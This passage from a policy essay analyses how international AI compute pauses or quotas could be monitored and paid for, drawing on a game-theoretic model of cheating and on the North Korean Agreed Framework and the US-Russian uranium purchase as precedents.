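In his main example, two countries stop improving their most advanced AI systems but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead, and both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs more than six months because it has fewer of the leader's methods left to adopt as the gap closes. In the model, adopting those methods normally accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

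If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has four times as much computing power and needs only 8.6 months. The gap between the two countries' AI systems has not changed, but the leader has less time to notice the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from an open race. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts development and the race begins. If the chance of timely discovery is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which falls to 2.5, the payoff from keeping the pause, when *p* is about 32 per cent. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it in time, although at that threshold a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times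 in three.

If the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to work harder to keep the same chance of finding hidden capacity in time. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because a pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race.

| Month of the pause | Follower's time to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
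| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the two countries can no longer support the agreement. If they also commit to matching safety research, and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable, and they can support it until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The model stops there because the pause, planned for 36 months, would end before a country that cheated could catch up.

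Other changes shorten the agreement or prevent it. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation fails after month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at Gan's standard monitoring cost. This suggests that a deal between the United States and a rival of similar strength would be hard to reach.

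The dates illustrate the problem and are not forecasts. Gan had no evidence for the values that governments place on survival and control, so he chose them, along with the monitoring cost. He took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that the leader would need 12 months for a successful secret advance of its own, however much computing power it had gained.

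Gan's definition of success is debatable too. He counts a follower as successful if it overtakes the leader's frozen systems, even though in his simulation the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. When he replaces his chosen risks of catastrophe with those from the simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Computing power may also be growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. At that pace, the agreement would last longer than in his example. When he made computing power double every three months, the agreement lasted only until month 10.9.

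The general result is more reliable than the specific dates. If a country's computing power grows while its AI systems don't improve, it can advance faster once it decides to cheat. MIRI's cap on training runs would allow this buildup unless members also limited chip production. A quota on total compute would prevent it while the quota held, but undeclared chips or secret work on algorithms would again shorten the time available to respond.

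### What payment changes

Suppose a state would gain 3 by hiding capacity, but has a 0.2 chance of being caught and losing future payments worth 20. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is more than the gain, so it does better to keep to the quota. If it believes that only half the money will arrive, its expected loss falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2, and it does better to hide capacity.

| Share of the payments the state expects to receive | Expected loss from hiding | Chance of discovery needed to deter it |
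|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | Above 15 per cent |
| Three-quarters | 3 | Above 20 per cent |
| Half | 2 | Above 30 per cent |
| A quarter | 1 | Above 60 per cent |
| None | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The last row also describes an unpaid quota with no other penalty for cheating. In this example, payment can only strengthen the state's incentive to be honest, but it has no effect if the state does not expect to receive it.

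Nobody knows the chance that hidden compute would be discovered. Epoch AI's middle guess of that chance for smuggling was 25 per cent. At that rate, the state would keep to the quota if it expected to be paid in full, but not if it expected only half the money. At 10 per cent, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would break the quota even if it expected full payment. Inspections should raise the chance of discovery, but the research on verification does not show by how much.

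The deterrent also weakens as the payer hands over the money. If the 20 arrives as 2 a year for ten years, only 14 is left after three years. The expected loss from hiding is then 2.8, slightly less than the gain. A state that was honest at the start could find cheating worthwhile in the fourth year, even though the deal had gone as planned.

The payer must also be willing to stop paying. That can be difficult, because the state may respond by lifting the limits on its declared chips too, just as North Korea ended its plutonium freeze when the oil shipments stopped. A state that expects the payer to overlook a violation for this reason has less to fear from being caught.

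Money spent on payments may also leave less for inspections. Gan does not include payments in his model, but we can make a rough check using his numbers. If the leader pays the follower 0.2, which the follower loses only if caught cheating, the chance of discovery needed to deter the follower falls from 32 to 29 per cent. But the leader also gains less from the pause, so it will spend less on monitoring. If the two countries still split the monitoring cost equally, the agreement fails about a month earlier than without the payment.

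Payment can also create hidden capacity where there would have been none. A state that refused an unpaid limit would build its data centres openly. If money persuades it to sign, it has to hide any capacity it still wants above the quota. The deal would probably reduce the state's total computing power but leave outsiders knowing less about it. A state might also leave some chips out of its first declaration to collect the payment without reducing its actual capacity.

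On balance, reliable payment discourages a state from hiding compute when inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding it. Unreliable payment is more dangerous, because it may be enough to get a state to sign but not enough to stop it from cheating. North Korea's experience is consistent with this, since it had good reason to doubt that the promised reactors would ever arrive. However, even reliable payment cannot deter a state from renting chips that the quota does not count, or from improving its algorithms. Neither would break the rules, so the state could collect the full payment while its AI became more capable.

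## How could payments be arranged to avoid the failures of 1994–2002?

Better terms of payment could have prevented the late oil deliveries and the long wait for the reactors, and might have kept the plutonium freeze going after the United States discovered the centrifuges. They could not have made North Korea prefer a freeze to a bomb. While KEDO was borrowing to pay for oil, the United States was buying weapons-grade uranium from Russia under a deal that ran for 20 years and reached its target. Russia interrupted that deal several times, mostly over the one part of the price it could not collect.

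### The Russian uranium purchase

In February 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004) describes the deal from inside the State Department. Russian plants diluted the uranium from about 90 per cent uranium-235 to the 4–5 per cent that power reactors use. USEC, a company that the US government owned until 1998, bought the diluted uranium and sold it to American electricity companies as fuel.

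USEC paid Russia for the enrichment work within 60 days of each delivery, according to GAO. The money came from the electricity companies, so the payments did not depend on a yearly vote in Congress.

Enrichment made up about two-thirds of the fuel's value, and the natural uranium normally needed to make the same fuel made up the rest. USEC was to pay for the natural uranium only once it had used or sold an equal amount. But American producers had won trade restrictions against cheap Soviet imports, so the uranium piled up unsold. In 1996 Congress gave Russia ownership of the uranium and a small, growing share of the American market, but prices were low and Russia still sold little.

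Russia stopped deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999. Congress provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from those two years' deliveries, and in March 1999 the two governments agreed that Russia could take home whatever it did not sell.

| Year | Weapons uranium due (tonnes) | Weapons uranium diluted (tonnes) | USEC's payment for enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
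| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |

USEC paid $15–16 million per tonne in each of these years. When Russia held back a tonne, it lost that income, and the United States paid only for what it received. By the end of 1999 Russia was 19 tonnes behind schedule, but it later made up the difference. The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013 (White House, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden*, 2013).

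The deal may have earned Russia as much as $17 billion, according to *Looking Back*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, both former Russian officials. In 1999, when the deal provided almost 3 per cent of the Russian government's revenue, nationalists in parliament proposed withdrawing from it. Rybachenkov argued that the nuclear industry badly needed the money, and parliament rejected the proposal.

However, Russia was selling something it no longer needed. By Western estimates, it would still have about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium after the sale, so its defences were barely affected. The United States also did not have to verify what was left. North Korea was agreeing to freeze its only plutonium programme in a deal with a country it feared. The United States received useful fuel from Russia, while the freeze gave it nothing it could resell.

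Russia declined to extend the deal after 2013 because it wanted its remaining surplus for its own power industry. American reactors had already used most of the fuel by then, so the end of the deal did not undo the earlier purchases. By contrast, a payer that stops paying for a freeze may lose everything it was paying for within weeks.

### Small payments or one large reward

The reactors were the main reward for the freeze, and eight years after signing, North Korea had only a building site. Long delays like this give a state reason to prepare for the deal to fail. Similarly, in the uranium purchase, Russia delivered steadily when USEC paid promptly and stopped when part of the payment was delayed.

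For a compute quota, the payer could send money every three months, after inspectors had counted the chips. If a payment did not arrive, the state would have given up only three months of computing. Volpe adds that a payer should provide the promised benefits for the whole term, so that the other side has no excuse to cheat.

But small payments deter cheating less as fewer of them remain. If a state expects 2 a year for ten years and will comply only while it has at least 15 left to lose, the payments stop deterring it after two and a half years.

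The payer could hand over half of each payment and put the other half in a reserve, which the state would lose if inspectors caught it cheating. The amount at stake would fall by only 1 a year and stay above 15 for five years. But the payer might invent a violation to keep the reserve, so the state would probably want a third party to hold it.

### Money set aside or voted every year

KEDO's members decided each year how much to give, and KEDO had to borrow more than a third of the first $120 million it spent on oil, according to the Arms Control Association.

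Payers could instead put the full amount into an account before the quota began, and a neutral bank could release part of it each time inspectors approved a count. If a compute deal cost as much as KEDO, about $200 million a year, a five-year term would require $1 billion at the start. Some legislatures would refuse, but the state being paid would find out before it had given anything up.

Once the money was in the account, politicians would find it harder to use as leverage in other disputes. From 1998 Congress made KEDO's funding depend partly on progress in missile talks. American officials similarly delayed the first contract for the uranium purchase until Ukraine had agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and later held up a new price formula until USEC had promised to build a modern enrichment plant. Both delays worked, but Timbie considers them "inherently risky".

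Creditors may also try to claim the money in a large account. In January 2000 a Swiss company, Noga, went to American courts to collect a debt from Russia, apparently hoping to seize the uranium money. Russia halted shipments in May and resumed them only after President Clinton issued an order protecting the payments.

Paying through a business avoids the annual vote, but the business may threaten to withdraw if it expects less profit. In 1999, a year after its privatisation, USEC asked the government for $200 million because falling prices had cut its expected profit. It threatened to leave the programme, and GAO found that officials had no plan for replacing it. The officials began interviewing other candidates, and USEC dropped its request. A company that sold a state computing services in exchange for restraint could make the same threat.

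### A baseline from before the talks

Setting the payment baseline at a date before the talks would remove the reward for last-minute building. The 1994 deal left that reward in place by counting two unfinished reactors.

The uranium purchase needed a similar rule. Russia could make reactor fuel from old warheads or in the ordinary way, and a buyer could not easily tell the difference. So the United States put instruments on the pipes at two Russian plants to check that weapons uranium was going in and diluted uranium was coming out. In 2000 USEC tentatively agreed to buy some newly made fuel as well. Officials in Washington found this hard to justify, because they had opened the American market to Russia only to get rid of weapons uranium.

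A compute baseline could be a list of chips, with serial numbers and proof that the state owned them on a certain date. If the state was paid for the difference between its baseline and its quota, it would have a reason to exaggerate the baseline, but inspectors could ask to see the chips.

An old baseline's main drawback is that it can be too low to produce a deal. Suppose a state had 100 units of compute on the baseline date and has 300 when it signs. Under a quota of 80, it would have to give up 220 units but would be paid for only 20, so it would probably refuse. A later date would raise the payment but also reward any state that had built more in the hope of being paid. The payers could compromise by raising the old baseline by the growth they would have expected from the state's record before anyone mentioned payment.

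### Restraint at named sites or openness everywhere

From 1994 to 2002, inspectors watched five sites while North Korea worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere. A payer could avoid this by paying partly for access to the whole country. The state would let inspectors visit any site at short notice and see the country's records of chip imports and electricity use, as well as its contracts for rented computing.

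Suppose half the payment is for keeping to the quota and half is for giving inspectors access. A state with a secret data centre would have to let inspectors in or lose half its money. A refusal would be enough to justify withholding that half, so the payer would not need to prove what was inside, the way the United States had to with the centrifuges.

The fee should cover the right to visit, with no extra charge for each visit. North Korea asked for $300 million to allow a visit to one tunnel at Kumchang-ri. If a state could charge for each visit, it could profit from looking suspicious.

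However, a state that is keeping to its quota may also refuse a visit, to protect military or commercial secrets. The payer would then be punishing it for secrecy unrelated to the quota. Inspectors from a third country could reduce the risk of spying, though the state might not trust them either.

### Graded penalties or full suspension

In November 2002 KEDO stopped all future oil shipments. Its only further penalty was to slow or stop work on the reactors. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, one dissatisfied party could bring back all the earlier UN sanctions, a powerful penalty but poorly suited to small violations.

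An agreement on compute could instead set penalties in advance. The payer might withhold a tenth of a payment for missing records and half for a refused visit, and might stop paying and take the reserve if inspectors found a hidden data centre. The state would know how much each violation would cost it and how to get the money back.

A state might treat a small penalty as a fee, and keep inspectors out for a month if it gained more than it lost. The penalty has to be larger than the likely gain, and should rise if the violation continues.

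### October 2002 with a smaller penalty

KEDO's response was already only a partial suspension. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002) reported that KEDO let a tanker with 47,000 tons of oil complete its voyage. KEDO said only that it would review its other work, and construction of the reactors continued for another year. North Korea still restarted its plutonium plants, so a partial penalty was not enough by itself.

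The penalty was harsh in other ways, though. North Korea lost all its future oil deliveries at once, and KEDO said its relations with North Korea would depend on the "complete and permanent elimination" of the nuclear weapons programme.

Suppose KEDO had cut the oil by a quarter in December 2002, from about 42,000 tonnes a month to 31,000. It could have offered to restore the full amount if North Korea explained its centrifuge purchases and handed over some of the tubes, as it did in 2007. If North Korea refused, KEDO would have cut another quarter every three months. In the meantime, the IAEA's inspectors would have stayed at Yongbyon and KEDO would have kept building the reactors.

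Under this plan, North Korea would have received about 190,000 more tonnes of oil before the shipments ended in September 2003. At roughly the 2001 price of $200 a tonne, the oil would have cost KEDO less than $40 million. The 25 kilograms of plutonium in North Korea's spent fuel would have stayed under seal for as long as the country accepted the plan.

Four things would have to be true for North Korea to accept:

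- **It still expected the reactors.** This is doubtful. Its foreign ministry complained on 25 October that only site preparation had been done in eight years, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*.
- **It could answer the first demand without giving up the whole programme.** An explanation and some tubes would have cost it much less than dismantling everything, but it would have had to admit what it had bought.
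- **It did not think an American attack was likely.** Bush said publicly that he had no intention of invading, but North Korea wanted a legal promise in the form of a non-aggression treaty.
- **It had not already decided to make more plutonium bombs.** If it had, it would have used even a small cut as an excuse.

The United States would also have had to keep supplying oil to a government it had caught cheating, and to negotiate with it. US officials refused to talk until North Korea agreed to abandon its weapons programmes, as PBS (2002) reported.

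North Korea offered to negotiate in October and waited four weeks after KEDO's announcement before saying it would restart the plants. This suggests it might have kept the freeze for some months if it had received some oil and a serious offer of talks. A smaller oil cut without talks would probably have failed, because it would not have addressed the reactors or North Korea's fear of attack. Even a successful compromise would have left the centrifuges in place until the two sides agreed on what to do with them.

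Agreeing on the penalties in 1994 would have helped. According to Kerr, North Korea said that stopping the oil violated the agreement. It could not easily have said this about a reduction it had accepted in writing.

### A freeze or the surrender of equipment

North Korea could restart its plutonium programme quickly because the freeze had left the spent fuel and reprocessing plant in place. If the fuel had left the country at the start, North Korea would have gained much less by expelling the inspectors.

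Ukraine shows that a state may give up something this valuable if it gets enough in return. It sent the warheads on its territory to Russia, and Russia compensated it with reactor fuel for the uranium inside 1,900 of them. The United States advanced Russia $160 million for the fuel, and Russia repaid the advance through later uranium deliveries. Ukraine also received security assurances and help with dismantling its nuclear forces.

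Payers could buy a state's surplus AI chips, then destroy them or take them abroad. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. Inspectors could count the chips as they left, and the state would have to replace them to regain that computing power.

The state could, however, spend the money on newer and better chips. Russia put part of its uranium income into its nuclear industry, including safety improvements at power stations. That was useful, but a state that sold old chips to buy new ones would defeat the purpose of the deal, so the deal would also need to limit chip imports.

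A state would also lose bargaining power with every chip it gave up. In Spaniel's model, it might refuse to give up any if it expected the payer to lose interest in paying once the chips were gone. Paying for each batch on delivery would help, as it did with Russia, but many governments would give up only the chips they could spare.

### Paying in chips or computing time

A payment in compute could add directly to the capability that the quota was meant to limit, whereas oil added little to North Korea's ability to make bombs. If a state cuts its own computing power from 100 units to 60 but receives access to 25 units abroad, it can still use 85. The payer has then bought a reduction of 15 units, not 40.

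Handing over new chips could be worse. A state that gave up 10,000 H100s and received 4,000 of the more powerful B200s would have fewer chips but no less computing power. It would also keep the new chips if the deal collapsed.

Giving a state remote access to computing power is safer than giving it chips, because the supplier can see how much the state uses and cut off access. The supplier could also let the state run approved AI systems but not train new ones. Light-water reactors had a similar appeal in 1994, because they would supply electricity but were harder to use for making weapons material than North Korea's graphite reactors. But the state might fear losing remote access, and extra computing power would still improve some of the approved systems.

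Any access to compute given as payment should count towards the state's quota. Cash would not directly give the state more compute, but the state could spend it on secret chips. Electricity, hospitals or debt relief would be harder to turn into AI, but they would still free up some of the state's own money.

### When the limit ends

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a first term of five years for a limit on the computing power used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, including preparation for AI systems that escape human control and for catastrophic misuse. Governments would have to approve the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

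He expects governments to raise the limit in steps as the risks fall. If a state is paid to accept a quota, the payment would have to fall as the quota rises. For example, if a state with a baseline of 100 saw its quota rise from 60 to 80, it would be giving up 20 instead of 40 and should receive half the money. That would give the state a financial reason to argue that AI was still dangerous and the payers a reason to argue that it was safe, so neither should decide alone when to raise the quota.

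The state might also ask for more money at the end of the first term. If the two-year extension required its consent, it could threaten to let the limit lapse. The original agreement should therefore fix the price of an extension.

Finke would let a government leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He mainly worries that a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could prevent members from responding in time. The notice period in MIRI's draft treaty is a year, which would give the other members more time to react to a withdrawal.

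Four months' notice is enough for a paid quota only if the state cannot start building until the notice period ends. Otherwise it could have a new data centre ready on the day it left. North Korea gave one day's notice when it left the NPT in 2003.

The agreement would also need to settle what each side owed. Most of KEDO's oil had been burned by the time the Agreed Framework collapsed, so nobody could have taken it back. With regular payments and a reserve, the terms could be:

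| How the deal ends | What the payer owes | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|
| The term expires | All payments due, and the reserve after a final inspection | Full access for that inspection |
| The state leaves with notice | Payments to the end of the notice period, and the reserve if the final inspection finds no violation | Compliance until the notice period ends, and any money paid for later months |
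| The payer leaves with notice | Payments to the end of the notice period, and the whole reserve unless inspectors have proved a violation | Compliance until the notice period ends |
| Inspectors prove serious cheating | Nothing more | The reserve, and any money paid for later months |

Under these terms, a state that left honestly would keep what it had earned, so it would have less reason to cheat while still collecting payments. The payer could not save money by leaving just before the reserve fell due. If the deal ended early, neither side would owe anything for the remaining years, but a state that had surrendered its chips would need time and money to replace them. It would probably ask for a higher price at the start to cover that risk.
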